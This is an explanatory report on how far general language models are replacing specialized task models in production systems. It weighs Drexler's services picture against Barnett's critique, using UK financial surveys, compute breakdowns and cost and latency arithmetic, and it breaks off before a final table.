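# Specialized machine learning in production systems, and how far general models are replacing it

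## Specialized models, general models and the services picture

In machine learning, a program's behavior comes from examples instead of rules written by a programmer. The result is a model, a mathematical function that takes an input, such as the details of a payment, and returns an output, such as the probability of fraud. Businesses use models to rank advertisements, forecast demand, inspect parts and steer machinery. Traditionally, a company builds a separate task model for each job, trained and deployed to make one kind of prediction or decision. Since the early 2020s, task models have faced competition from general models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. General models learn from broad data, and users can direct them to many unrelated tasks.

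Card payments show how a specialized model differs from a general one. When a customer taps a card, the bank's fraud model receives a few facts (such as the amount, the merchant and the time since the card was last used) and returns one number within milliseconds, which is all it can do. The bank compares that number with a threshold and approves or declines the payment. A chatbot given the same facts would probably produce a sensible paragraph about whether the payment looks fraudulent, but the customer would have to wait for it. The chatbot's training text included a lot about fraud, but not the bank's own records of which payments turned out to be fraudulent. If it called a payment "probably" fraudulent, there would be no reason to expect that word to match the actual rate of fraud among similar payments.

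How far general models can take over such jobs is a practical matter for banks, and it is also evidence in a dispute about what form advanced AI will take. Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, set out one side of that dispute in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). In his view, the services picture, he expected advanced AI to consist of many bounded services instead of one unified agent.

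### How models learn and run

Training is the process that sets a model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. For a fraud model the examples are past payments $x_i$, each with a label $y_i$ that records whether the payment proved fraudulent. The training algorithm looks for the parameters $\theta$ that make the average error

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(f_\theta(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

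as small as possible. Here $f_\theta(x_i)$ is the model's output for payment $i$, and $L$ is a penalty that grows as the output departs from the label.

Inference is the use of the finished model on new inputs. Developers can keep it separate from training, and usually do. Drexler points out that each released version of an AI system can be a fixed piece of software that performs without learning anything further. A developer pays for a training run once and can spread that cost over every later use, but pays for inference with each new answer.

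Developers of large models usually train them in stages. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns from a very large body of data. A language model, for example, learns by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Fine-tuning then continues the training for a particular purpose on a much smaller set of examples, such as a few thousand insurance claims labeled with the correct category. A foundation model is a pretrained model that serves as the base for many tasks. It may be a general model, or it may be trained on only one kind of data, such as card transactions.

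Many models turn each input into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar things close together. A common measure of closeness between two embeddings $a$ and $b$ is cosine similarity, $\frac{a\cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$. It equals 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction, and is near 0 for two random embeddings with hundreds of dimensions. Comparing embeddings makes searching for similar items very fast. Drexler cites a method that the retailer Alibaba used to recommend products. It finds the 100 nearest neighbors among more than ten million embeddings in milliseconds on a single processor.

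Distillation transfers ability from a large model to a small one. Developers run the large model on many inputs, record its outputs, and train the small model to reproduce them. The small model usually handles a narrower range of tasks, but it costs much less to run.

### What Drexler claimed

Writing on AI risk in the 2010s often assumed a single superintelligent agent that improves itself and pursues goals in the world. Drexler started from software that developers were already producing to translate, recognize faces or steer cars. He called each of these a service, meaning a task that a system performs for a client, and expected services to multiply until they covered practically anything people want done. In a 2018 talk also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler explained that "comprehensive" in "comprehensive AI services" (CAIS) plays the same role as "general" in "artificial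 general intelligence". The 2019 report combines this description with advice, because Drexler also considers a world of services safer. The description consists of four claims that readers can check separately.

One claim is that bounded, separately developed systems serve most tasks. Drexler expected translation, theorem proving, aircraft design and military strategy to run on substantially distinct systems, each of which would call on narrower ones. He noted that distinct networks were already used to recognize faces, classify images, play Go and predict the properties of molecules. A bounded system has a limited task but can draw on broad knowledge. For example, a translation system might use knowledge of chemistry, history and psychology but only translate text.

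Drexler also claimed that specialization is efficient. Organic chemistry and financial management have little to do with each other, so separate systems can learn them in parallel, and merging their daily work would gain nothing. He called generality "a challenge, not a default". Researchers at the time struggled to transfer learning even between similar games, and he found it hard to imagine what a single system that generalized across all human knowledge would be. His most striking evidence was a Google translation model in which a managing component sent fragments of sentences to a few of several thousand small "expert" networks, which specialized during training without being assigned subjects. But those experts were all parts of one network, trained in a single process, so the example shows that division of labor is efficient, not that separate developers will build the parts.

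In Drexler's account, broad competence comes from combining services. A self-driving car that talks to its passengers would contain components for vision, planning, speech recognition and conversation. Drexler doubted that one undifferentiated system could learn all of this well from a single training signal. Children chasing balls, for example, are rare on roads but common on playgrounds, so a model of human behavior trained across many settings would serve the car better than one that learns only from driving. He proposed using embeddings to match tasks with services. The system would represent each task and each service as a point in the same space and send each task to the nearest service. Broader services would cover larger regions of that space.

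Existing services will not cover some tasks, but Drexler argued that developing new services to fill these gaps could itself be automated. By 2019 researchers had programs that searched for better network designs and training settings, though people still had to define what the programs searched through. He expected AI to take over more of the development process, from interpreting a client's request to testing the new system and upgrading it in use.

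### Barnett's objection and Drexler's reply

Drexler wrote the report between 2016 and 2018, before OpenAI released GPT-2, the language model that first drew wide attention to what pretraining on text could do. Matthew Barnett, who writes on AI forecasting, argued in *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* (2023) that the report had left out foundation models. It gave him the impression of an economy that trains a new model from scratch for every task. That is tolerable if training takes little compute, but extremely wasteful when a good model takes $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations to train.

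Barnett illustrated the point with invented prices. In the example, automating any one task from scratch costs \$1 trillion, while a general model costs \$999 billion and each adaptation of it costs \$1 billion. The two approaches cost the same for one task. For ten tasks, separate models cost \$10 trillion and adapting a general model costs \$1.009 trillion. For a hundred tasks, the totals are \$100 trillion and \$1.099 trillion. Barnett concluded that a few firms would supply the base models, that most important AI systems would be built from them, and that a flaw in a base model could appear in everything built on it.

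Barnett still saw a role for specialization. A general model costs more to run than a small one, so after fine-tuning it, a firm will want to compress it as far as the job allows. Translation might need only a small model, while a chief executive's work might benefit from as much generality as possible. Barnett also granted that the core of Drexler's model might be sound, and that Drexler might not have meant that specialized models would be trained from scratch. Drexler's text supports that reading, since it describes developers who look for a trained network close to a new task and fine-tune it. Drexler did not anticipate that a single network could be close to nearly all tasks.

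A commenter on Barnett's essay thought he was too generous to Drexler. Drexler had described a modular world, the commenter wrote, but the field had produced three big laboratories with three big models. If different companies had millions of fine-tuned versions of the largest models, that would have looked somewhat like the forecast, but in 2023 the commenter saw this only among smaller models such as Llama and Falcon. Barnett agreed that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, was general and not very modular, and that this counted against Drexler. But he maintained that GPT-4 was still a bounded service, and that work can be divided among general workers, since human labor is modular even though human assistants can do many things.

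*Orchestrating Intelligence* (Drexler, 2025) fits language models into the services picture by treating generality as one more specialty. In his account, large models interpret requests, keep track of context and delegate to smaller models, which do the specialized and high-volume work. His example is Biomni, a Stanford system in which a language model coordinates 150 specialized biomedical tools, 105 software packages and 59 databases.

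He also made an argument from cost. The computation for a training run is proportional to the number of parameters times the amount of training data. Since the best amount of data grows in proportion to the parameters, the computation grows with the square of model size. The computation used to train one model of 500 billion parameters could therefore train 100 models of 50 billion or 10,000 models of 5 billion. The smaller models would answer 10 to 100 times as many requests per dollar and together hold 10 to 100 times as much information.

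The arithmetic is right, but by the same proportional rule, the 10,000 small models together need 100 times as much training data as the large one, and the data must differ if the models are to learn different things. Drexler does acknowledge that his calculation leaves out some requirements, including data curation and the expert knowledge it takes. He attributes the limited results of specialization so far to these requirements and to the difficulty of coordinating many models, and he expects AI assistance to reduce both.

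Drexler concedes that he had no idea how strong and general language models could become, that training on everything at once "has proved unexpectedly powerful", and that capital turned out to be cheaper than time, knowledge and human coordination. After these concessions, the claim that specialization is worthwhile, which described current practice in 2019, is largely a forecast in the 2025 essay about what will happen once coordination gets cheaper.

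Drexler is more confident in a later retrospective, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, where he writes that systems with many components have become dominant. In support, he quotes a February 2024 statement by Berkeley AI Research that makes a much weaker claim, that such systems increasingly produce the best results. Having many components also doesn't show that a system uses specialized models, since the components may all be the same general model given different instructions.

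### Three outcomes and their tests

There are three possible outcomes for any job. A company may keep its task models, with separate ones for fraud, credit limits and customer complaints. A domain model may replace them. This is a large model trained on one kind of data, such as payments or ad clicks, that serves many tasks within that domain. Task models and domain models are both specialized models. Finally, the company may retire its specialized model and send the work to a general model, meaning a language model with suitable instructions.

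This report classifies each task by the model that performs it at inference. A small fraud classifier distilled from a language model therefore still counts as a specialized model, though its origin supports Barnett's argument. If a chatbot calls a bank's fraud model and reports the score, the general model has taken over the conversation, but the specialized model still makes the prediction.

| Claim in the services picture | Findings that would support it | Findings that would count against it |
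|---|---|---|
| Bounded, separately developed systems serve most tasks | Firms run distinct models for distinct jobs and train them on their own data | A few general models, or light adaptations of them, do most of the jobs |
| Specialization pays | In direct comparisons specialized models are cheaper or more accurate, and the lead lasts as general models improve | General models match them at an acceptable cost, or the lead shrinks with each release |
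| Broad competence comes from composing services | Products with wide abilities get clearly worse when engineers take out the specialized components | One general model does as well alone, or fills every role itself |
| The development of new services is itself automated | AI systems build, test and update specialized models with little human labor | Each new model still takes a team of experts, or a general model does new jobs directly and leaves nothing to develop |

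These tests are stricter than Drexler's own wording. He wrote that services "will or readily could be" distinct systems, and almost no observation could contradict "readily could be". Boundedness alone is also too easy a test, because a general model that a company confines to sorting invoices is performing a bounded service in his sense. Separate development is a harder test to pass. The continued use of a specialized model is weak evidence that it has an advantage over a general one, since a bank may keep an old model because replacing it is troublesome or because a regulator has approved it. Only a comparison on the same task, with costs included, can distinguish those reasons from a real advantage.

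Domain models do not fit neatly into either Drexler's account or Barnett's. Drexler's own report includes an early example, a Google translation network trained on 12 language pairs. It had 278 million parameters, no more than a network for a single pair, and came reasonably close to the best single-pair systems. The language pairs shared the cost of one model, as Barnett described, so they did not each need a separate one. But the network learned from translated sentences, could only translate, and was not built from a general model. Similarly, if a payments company replaces twenty task models with one model of its own transactions, it runs far fewer separate systems, as Barnett would expect, but its use of general models does not increase.

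## How much deployed machine learning is specialized

The share of deployed machine learning that is specialized depends on what one counts. Suppose a bank runs one fraud model and its staff use a chatbot for ten kinds of paperwork. Ten of the bank's eleven uses of AI rely on a general model, but the specialized fraud model makes almost all of the AI decisions about customers' money. Some published figures count systems, while others count processor time or training jobs, so they can't be compared directly.

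### One company in six units

A hypothetical online retailer has 40 forecasting models, one for each product category, which run overnight to predict how much of each product will sell. A ranking model orders the products on every page, and a fraud model checks every purchase. The company also pays for access to one general model, which its staff use for nine purposes, including answering customers, writing product descriptions, summarizing contracts and drafting code.

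On an ordinary day the ranking model handles 2 million page requests, using 25 milliseconds of processor time for each. The forecasting models produce 200,000 forecasts at 2 milliseconds each, and the fraud model checks 100,000 orders at 1 millisecond each. The general model answers 200,000 requests at 1 second each. The specialized models cost \$1.2 million a year, mostly in salaries, and the general model costs \$400,000. Managers guess that the specialized models bring in \$40 million of profit and the general model \$10 million.

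| Unit | Specialized models | General model | Specialized share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 42 | 1 | 98% |
| Use cases | 3 | 9 | 25% |
| Requests per day | 2.3 million | 200,000 | 92% |
| Processor time per day | 50,500 seconds | 200,000 seconds | 20% |
| Spending per year | \$1.2 million | \$0.4 million | 75% |
| Profit per year (managers' guess) | \$40 million | \$10 million | 80% |

Some of these gaps would appear at almost any company. Because one general model serves many uses, specialized models will nearly always make up a larger share of models than of use cases. Their share of requests is also larger than their share of processor time, because a language model does far more computing per answer than a ranking model does. If the general model needed only a tenth of the processor time to do the same work, the specialized share of processor time would rise from 20% to about 72%,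 even though no model's role had changed.

Even after a unit is chosen, the specialized share depends on how it is counted. The table treats forecasting as one use case, which gives a share of 25%. Counting each product category separately would make 42 of 51 use cases specialized, or 82%. Similarly, one page request may require the ranking model to score hundreds of products, so counting scores instead of requests would put the specialized share close to 100%.

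### The British financial surveys

The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) regulate British financial firms. Their third survey of firms' use of AI, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), drew responses from 118 firms, including 50 UK banks, 19 insurers and 18 international banks. Three quarters already used AI. The median firm reported nine use cases, but the median was 39 among large UK banks and 49 among large international banks.

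Gradient-boosted trees were the most common type of model, at 32% of use cases. This method adds up the predictions of many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of those before it, and works well on customer and transaction records. Transformers, the network design behind today's language models, came second with 10%. Random forests and single decision trees followed, and firms also listed linear models, older kinds of neural network and clustering methods. In a separate question, firms classed 17% of their use cases as foundation models.

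The 17% for foundation models seems inconsistent with the 10% for transformers, because nearly all well-known foundation models are transformers. This may be because some firms put purchased models under "third-party or proprietary", a separate category in the breakdown by type. Both numbers are best treated as approximate. The 17% is also more likely to overstate the share of general models than to understate it, since some foundation models are specialized for a domain.

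Foundation models' share of use cases was highest in departments that work mainly with text, at 29% in legal and 28% in human resources. Operations and IT had the most foundation-model use cases, about 30% of the total.

The regulators also asked firms to rate the materiality of each use case, meaning its importance based on the money or number of customers involved, the model's weight in business decisions, and the possible effect on the firm's solvency. Firms rated 62% of all use cases low, 22% medium and 16% high. For foundation model use cases, the figures were 71%, 17% and 12%.

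In 2024, foundation models made up 17% of all use cases, and 12% of those were high-materiality, or about 2% of all use cases. High-materiality use cases of every kind made up 16% of the total. Foundation models therefore accounted for roughly 13% of the uses that firms considered most important, compared with 17% of uses overall. The difference is small, but it is what one would expect if firms trusted their older models with the most important work.

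### Two years later

The regulators published the fourth survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), on 26 October 2026. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 firms responded, and 105 of them completed the full questionnaire. The share of firms using AI had risen from 75% to 86%. Generative AI, meaning models that produce text, images or code, made up 56% of the systems firms reported.

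The 56% is not directly comparable with the 17% from 2024, because the earlier figure covered foundation models, including any that only sort or score things, whereas the 56% covers generative AI. The regulators also cautioned that the two surveys differed in respondents and scope. Neither DIGIT nor Wraight (2026), in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*, gives a new share for gradient boosting, so the 32% share is still the 2024 figure. But the rise from 17% to 56% is too large to be mostly due to the change of category. If each reported system counts as one task, general models probably now do most of the reported AI tasks at these firms, which is evidence against Drexler's claim that separately developed systems serve most tasks.

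Many of the new systems seem to do work that no specialized model did before. Operations and IT grew from about 22% of reported systems to 31%, and no other area exceeds 11%. Of the firms that answered the full survey, 80% had deployed AI agents, most often for office productivity and coding. No more than 9% used agents, or planned to within the next year, for sensitive steps such as executing trades, initiating payments or approving outcomes for customers. This suggests that most of the growth has been outside those decisions, although a firm could use a general model in them without calling it an agent.

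*The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), from CCAF, a research center at Cambridge, describes the industry as moving from classical machine learning towards generative and agentic systems. The share of specialized systems can fall even when their number holds steady or grows, so such a shift need not involve the replacement that the wording suggests. If the invented retailer found 12 more uses for its general model and retired nothing, the specialized share of its use cases would fall from 25% to 12.5%, but the same three specialized systems would still be running.

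Wraight reports that firms in the survey rated around 7% of systems as high materiality in 2026, down from 16% in 2024, yet the number of such systems rose. The total number of reported systems must therefore have grown by a factor of more than 16/7, or about 2.3.

The same arithmetic gives a rough lower bound for specialized models. If the 2024 total is set at 100 systems, 17 were foundation models and 83 were not, and the 2026 total must be more than 229. Of the 2026 systems, 44%, or more than 100, were not generative AI. The number of non-generative systems therefore rose by at least a fifth, while their share fell from 83% to 44%. Rounding in the reported figures could lower this minimum rise to about 8%.

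The number of responding firms also grew, from 118 to 196, so the number of non-generative systems per respondent could have fallen by as much as a quarter and still satisfied the bound. These totals rule out a collapse in the use of older models, but they don't show whether a typical bank has begun to retire some. The regulators would have to follow the same firms from one survey to the next to find out.

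### Why such counts mislead

*Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* (Whittaker, 2026) describes the 2026 survey as voluntary, and a firm with an active AI program may be more willing to fill in a long questionnaire about it. Wraight notes that the ten firms with the most systems accounted for 43% of all systems reported in 2026, while almost half of firms had ten or fewer systems. An overall generative share of 56% could therefore mean 80% at those ten firms and 38% elsewhere, or 30% at those ten and about 76% elsewhere.

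The survey may miss old models because their owners no longer think of them as AI. In 2024 the regulators defined AI as the simulation of human intelligence by machines, including systems that show learning, decision-making or problem solving. A bank that has scored loan applications with the same kind of statistical formula for 20 years might or might not list it under that definition. Some respondents did list linear models, so the survey includes some of these older models. Any it misses are nearly all specialized, so leaving them out makes general models look more common than they are.

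Pilots probably have a similar effect. Trying a general model on a new job requires no training data, so trials are easy to start and companies accumulate many of them. Each firm decides when a trial has become a use case, and from then on a tool that five lawyers use to summarize contracts counts as much as the model that screens every payment. The drop in the high-materiality share from 16% to 7% is consistent with firms having added many minor uses.

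Models inside purchased products are harder to correct for, because missing them could undercount either specialized or general models. A payment processor's fraud score may use boosted trees that the client bank never lists. A customer-service product may send requests to a language model without the client knowing much about it. Third-party systems rose from 17% of the reported total in 2022 to 33% in 2024 and 39% in 2026. They now make up 53% of high-materiality systems, up from 35% two years earlier.

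Firms know much less about third-party systems than about those they build themselves. Wraight reports that 24% of respondents claimed deep knowledge of their third-party systems, compared with 77% for systems they had built. For third-party systems, 81% relied on vendors' assurances and contracts. Respondents to the Bank of England survey had already named embedded or "hidden" models in 2024 among the risks they expected to grow most. Firms are therefore least able to say what kind of model they use in many of their most important systems.

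### Shares of computing

Large technology companies have sometimes published how they divide their computing among kinds of models. These figures are based on the companies' own measurements rather than questionnaires, but they come from different years and cover different activities.

In *The Architectural Implications of Facebook's DNN-based Personalized Recommendation*, Gupta, Wu and colleagues (2020) measured how processor cycles, the ticks of a processor's clock, were used in a Facebook production data center. Recommendation models, which choose the posts and other items each user sees, took up to 79% of the cycles used for AI inference. The rest went to other work, such as models for images and sequences. Facebook may have had hundreds of recommendation models in use, but three classes of similarly designed models took 65% of the inference cycles.

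This result also depends on counting cycles. Recommendation models spend much of their time fetching embeddings from very large tables, which keeps a processor busy without much arithmetic. Gupta and colleagues found that these lookups perform about 0.25 arithmetic operations per byte read, compared with 141 for a typical layer of an image-recognition network. If the engineers had counted arithmetic instead, the share of recommendation models would probably have been well below 79%.

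Google's figures cover a longer period. *TPU v4* (Jouppi, Kurian and colleagues, 2023) lists how much of the use of several generations of TPUs, Google's own AI chips, came from each type of model.

| Date and activity | Recommendation models and simple networks | Recurrent networks (mainly language and speech) | Convolutional networks (mainly images) | Transformers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2016, inference | 61% | 29% | 5% | none listed |
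| April 2019, training and inference | 27% | 21% | 24% | 21% |
| February 2020, inference | 25% | 29% | 18% | 28% |
| October 2022, training | 24% | 2% | 12% | 57% |

Only the first and third rows describe the same activity, and each row comes from a different chip, so the first column is weak evidence of a long decline. From 2019 on, recommendation's share stayed near a quarter. Between the last two rows, transformers doubled their share, while the combined share of recurrent and convolutional networks fell from 47% to 14%. The change from inference to training may account for part of that, but transformers seem to be replacing older designs for language and images, with little effect on ranking.

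The transformer column also includes some specialized models. Jouppi and colleagues divide the 57% into 31% for large language models and 26% for BERT, a Google text model from 2018 that developers usually fine-tune for one task, such as classifying documents. So in October 2022, just before ChatGPT came out, large language models, the most clearly general type, used under a third of the training time on these chips.

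A count of training jobs can be misleading because some jobs use far more chips than others. The same paper reports that on one day in November 2022, 29% of the slices in use (a slice is the group of chips assigned to a job) had fewer than 64 chips, and about 8% had 2,048 or more. If all the jobs ran equally long, the largest 8% of slices held over half of the chips, and the smallest 29% held about one percent.

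This matters for the newest evidence, which is about job sizes. In October 2026, engineers at Meta (Facebook's parent company) and the chipmaker AMD described Meta's current recommendation training in *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (Zhang, Rahman and colleagues, 2026). They put the 25th percentile of jobs at 8 graphics processors (GPUs), the 75th at 64 and the 99th at 128. They contrast this with language models, which developers train as single models at extreme scale. For recommendation, Meta trains many distinct, moderate-size models for different parts of its products, and together they account for millions of attempted training jobs.

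This figure fits the services picture better than any other here, because one of the largest AI developers, which could train a single huge model for everything, still trains many separate ones on its own data. But the millions of jobs don't correspond to millions of deployed models, since the engineers also say they run orders of magnitude more training trials than final models. "Moderate" refers to the number of GPUs, not necessarily the size of the models. The ten production models tested range from about 100 million to 3.6 trillion parameters.

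The percentiles also don't show how large the largest jobs are. Zhang and colleagues mention in passing that Meta trains a domain model, a foundation model for ads, on about 1,000 GPUs, the same number as 125 jobs that use 8 GPUs each. A few models like it could use more hardware than hundreds of the smaller jobs while adding little to a count of jobs.

None of this evidence updates the 79% figure, which comes from a 2020 paper and covers inference before chatbots had a mass audience. The 2026 percentiles describe the size of the training jobs, not the fraction of Meta's computing they use. Because a language model needs much more computing per request, recommendation could have lost a large part of its share by now even if Meta has not retired any ranking models.

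## Response time, volume and the cost of each prediction

Ranking a page of posts with a language model can take 100,000 times as much computing as ranking it with a task model. Whether that matters depends on how many requests arrive and how quickly each needs an answer. Ten seconds is an acceptable wait for a lawyer who needs a contract summarized, but too long for a shopper loading each page of an online store.

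### Latency budgets and batches

A latency budget is the longest a product can take to respond. Matt Steiner, a vice president at Meta, told Sekar and Lyons that the company has roughly one second to load a feed and its ads (*Meta VP Matt Steiner on Ads Infra, GPUs, MTIA, and LLM-Written Kernels*). The ranking model gets only part of that second, because the system also has to find the candidate ads and deliver the result. *RecoGEM* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, allows its recommendation models 100 milliseconds. MLCommons, the industry group behind the MLPerf speed tests, sets a limit of 80 milliseconds in its current recommendation benchmark.

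Companies usually apply such limits to tail latency, often the 99th percentile (P99), the time within which 99% of requests finish. An average doesn't show how long the slowest requests take. On two GPUs, MLCommons's sample program for the benchmark answered half of its requests within 75 milliseconds, but the slowest 1% took at least 285 milliseconds. A page that waits for several models is more likely to be slow. If each page waits for ten models, and each model is independently slow on 1% of requests, about 10% of pages will be slow.

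The response-time budget affects cost because it limits batch size. A GPU does thousands of calculations in parallel, so it works most efficiently on many requests at once. Suppose each batch takes 10 milliseconds of fixed overhead plus half a millisecond per request. A single request then takes 10.5 milliseconds, or 95 requests a second. A batch of 20 takes 20 milliseconds, or 1,000 requests a second, and a batch of 180 takes 100 milliseconds, or 1,800 a second. A company with a 20-millisecond budget needs almost twice as many GPUs to handle the same traffic as one that can wait 100 milliseconds. Real systems have to use smaller batches than this, because requests also spend time waiting for a batch to fill.

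Throughput figures mean little without a latency limit. *From Generation to Scoring* (2026) compares two ways LinkedIn can use a language model to judge how well items match a query. When the model wrote its judgments as text, it produced 5,100 per second per GPU with no latency limit, but only 2,500 when 99% of requests had to finish within a second. When it scored many items in one pass without writing text, the rate fell from 6,300 to 4,800. The limit therefore doubled the hardware needed for the first method and increased it by about 30% for the second.

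### A worked example

A simple formula gives a first estimate of the hardware bill:

$$\text{accelerators} = \frac{\text{requests per second} \times \text{items scored per request} \times \text{operations per item}}{\text{usable operations per second per accelerator}}$$

An accelerator is a GPU or another chip built for this kind of arithmetic. Suppose a service receives 1 million requests a second, which is what Meta's three billion daily users would generate if each made about 30 requests a day. Each request has 500 candidates, and each accelerator delivers $3\times10^{14}$ usable operations per second, 30% of its peak of $10^{15}$.

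Suppose a task model needs $10^8$ operations per candidate. A language model needs roughly two operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) it processes. With 10 billion parameters and 500 tokens per candidate, that comes to $2\times10^{10}\times500=10^{13}$ operations per candidate. A third design uses a language model with 1 billion parameters to process 500 tokens of the user's history once per request. The last column assumes an accelerator costs \$2 an hour.

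| Design | Operations per request | Accelerators | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task model scores each candidate | $5\times10^{10}$ | about 170 | \$3 million |
| 1-billion-parameter model reads the history once | $10^{12}$ | about 3,300 | \$58 million |
| 10-billion-parameter model reads every candidate | $5\times10^{15}$ | about 17 million | \$290 billion |

No company would pay the last of these bills to rank a feed. The middle design costs 20 times as much as the task model, which a large advertising business might accept if it improved sales enough. (Its figure leaves out the smaller job of comparing each candidate with the history.)

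The same 100,000-fold gap hardly matters at low volume. If an insurer runs 10,000 documents of 500 tokens each through the 10-billion-parameter model every day, one accelerator can do the day's work in less than six minutes. This helps explain why general models could spread so quickly through the office work in the British surveys without displacing the models that handle every transaction.

LinkedIn's measurements are close to the formula's prediction. Li, He and colleagues (2025) tested a language model with 0.6 billion parameters that judges how well job postings fit a search. The median posting has about 900 tokens, so the formula predicts about 280 postings per second on one accelerator. Their paper, *MixLM*, reports 290 per second on an NVIDIA H100, a common data-center GPU, with 99% of requests finishing within half a second.

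Many task models are even smaller than the one in the example. *DRanker* (Khokher, Nemirovsky and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model that orders titles on the Disney+ homepage has about 7 million parameters and makes tens of millions of predictions a second. If each prediction used every parameter once, 30 million predictions a second would require less arithmetic than two accelerators can perform.

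The formula counts only arithmetic, so its result can be far too low when a system spends much of its time on other work. The current MLPerf model needs about 260 billion operations per request, so by the formula one accelerator should handle about 1,150 requests a second. MLCommons's sample program handled 300 a second on one H100 and 1,000 on eight. In the eight-GPU test, GPU calculation took 26 of the 60 milliseconds in an average request. Most of the rest was spent waiting in a queue and copying data to the GPU. A company would run a faster program than this deliberately simple one but would still have to store and search the one-terabyte embedding table.

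The formula also assumes that a language model only reads its input and gives a score. If the model writes an answer, it must produce the tokens one at a time, and the chip must fetch all the parameters from memory for each token. For 10 billion parameters at two bytes each, a chip that reads 3 terabytes a second needs almost 7 milliseconds per token. A 50-token explanation would take a third of a second, which exceeds Kuaishou's limit even if the arithmetic took no time. Batching lets many users share each read of the parameters, but it doesn't make any one answer arrive sooner.

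### How engineers narrow the gap

The largest reductions in computation often come from doing work once per request instead of once per candidate. MLCommons's benchmark model uses 260 billion operations to process a history of about 7,000 events, then reuses the result for 2,000 candidates. That is 130 million operations per candidate, about three times the 40 million needed by the model it replaced, which dates from three years earlier. MLCommons reports a 6,500-fold increase per candidate, but that figure counts the full 260 billion operations for each one. If the system also keeps the processed history for the user's next visit, it avoids another 80% to 90% of the work.

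Sharing the query's computation across candidates helps much less when the candidates contain most of the text. Suppose a search has a 100-token query and 250 job postings of 900 tokens each. A language model that processes the query again with every posting processes 250,000 tokens in total. Processing the query only once reduces the total to 225,100.

LinkedIn therefore also shortened the postings by using a second language model to compress each one in advance into an embedding, which takes the place of about two tokens during a search. In the example, this leaves 600 tokens. Li and colleagues measured the same pattern. Sharing the query raised throughput from 270 to 290 postings a second with full text, but from 3,000 to 22,000 with compressed postings. Ranking quality, as scored by another of LinkedIn's language models, fell from 0.943 to 0.924, where 1 is a perfect order. LinkedIn accepted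 the loss and moved all of its job-search traffic to the new system.

The savings can be even larger when there are more candidates. *LRanker* (2026) reports that a conventional ranker with 8 billion parameters took over 21 minutes to score 24,697 passages for one query, while a design that used stored embeddings took 20 milliseconds. However, precomputation only works on information a company has in advance. A bank can process a cardholder's history overnight, but it has to wait until a payment is made to process it.

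Low-precision arithmetic stores numbers in fewer bits, so a chip can move and multiply more of them per second. Meta uses 8-bit numbers in its largest ad-ranking model, but only in the layers where tests showed little loss of accuracy. Going from 16 bits to 8 cuts memory traffic by at most about half, so it can't close a gap of several thousandfold.

Using a smaller model saves more computation. LinkedIn trained a judge with 7 billion parameters and distilled it into the 0.6-billion-parameter ranker, which needs less than a tenth as many operations per token. *Semantic Search At LinkedIn* (2026) describes another system, for which engineers removed parts of a language model until 375 million parameters remained. Software improvements then raised its throughput from 750 to 2,000 items a second per GPU.

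Each of these steps also makes the model less general. LinkedIn's ranker started as a pretrained language model, which fits Barnett's account. At inference, though, it is now a task model, as in Drexler's account, that takes a query and a stored embedding and returns a single number.

### Two large models in production

Meta's Adaptive Ranking Model, which launched on Instagram in late 2025, shows how large a specialized model can get within tight limits on response time and computation. Meta says its latency is on the order of 100 milliseconds and that it uses about 10 billion operations per token. The model computes the user's signals once per request and shares them with all the candidate ads inside the GPU. According to Steiner, it also uses more computation for people with long histories, because there is more to learn from them. Meta reports 3% more conversions (purchases and other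 actions that advertisers want) among the users it targeted.

Meta compares the model's complexity to that of leading language models. The model has about a trillion parameters, but most are entries in embedding tables, and it looks up only a few of these for each request. At two operations per parameter, 10 billion operations per token correspond to a language model with about 5 billion active parameters. Meta hasn't published how many requests each GPU handles, so the cost per prediction is unknown. The GPUs achieve 35% of their peak arithmetic rate, close to the 30% in the worked example.

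Kuaishou runs its generative recommendation models on software called RecoGEM. These models write out the identifiers of items to show instead of scoring a list of candidates. Each identifier has only a few tokens, but the model builds hundreds of possible identifiers at once. In one setting it keeps 512 partial identifiers and considers 8,192 continuations of each, so at every step it must pick the best 512 of about 4.2 million options. RecoGEM first takes the best 512 continuations of each partial identifier, then picks the best 512 of the 262,144 that remain. This gives the exact top 512, because an option that ranks below 512 others in its own group can't be in the overall top 512.

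Yang and colleagues compared RecoGEM with a version that used general-purpose GPU routines and one execution plan for all steps. Both processed requests in batches of 32.

| Model | Software | Requests per second | P99 latency |
|---|---|---|---|
| OneModel, 0.2 billion parameters | RecoGEM | 1,053 | 30.8 ms |
| OneModel, 0.2 billion parameters | General-purpose version | 366 | 89.0 ms |
| OneRec-v2, 4 billion parameters | RecoGEM | 526 | 61.5 ms |
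| OneRec-v2, 4 billion parameters | General-purpose version | 286 | 112.5 ms |

The larger model met the 100-millisecond limit only with the specialized software. Kuaishou's traffic has peaked at 60,000 requests a second. To handle all of it with OneModel, the company would need about 57 copies of the system with RecoGEM or 164 with the general-purpose version. The paper identifies the hardware only as data-center GPUs, so these rates can't be compared with LinkedIn's.

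Kuaishou's engineers first tried to adapt software built to serve language models, but found this took more work than starting over. That software is designed for long texts and a model that stays the same for a while, but Kuaishou's system updates model parameters up to 107 times a minute. The company's models now generate output the way a language model does, but they and the software around them remain specialized.

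### How long a cost gap lasts

General models are getting cheaper quickly. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026), Roodman and Bye of the research group Epoch AI found that the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games fell about 13-fold a year. The decline is fastest when a level of performance is new, at 75-fold a year, and slows to 4.7-fold two years later. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a lower overall rate of about 5- to 10-fold a year.

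If the general model costs $G$ times as much as the specialized one, and the two get cheaper by factors of $g$ and $s$ a year, the gap closes after

$$t=\frac{\ln G}{\ln(g/s)}$$

years. The first two columns of results below hold the specialized model's cost fixed, and the third assumes that it falls threefold a year.

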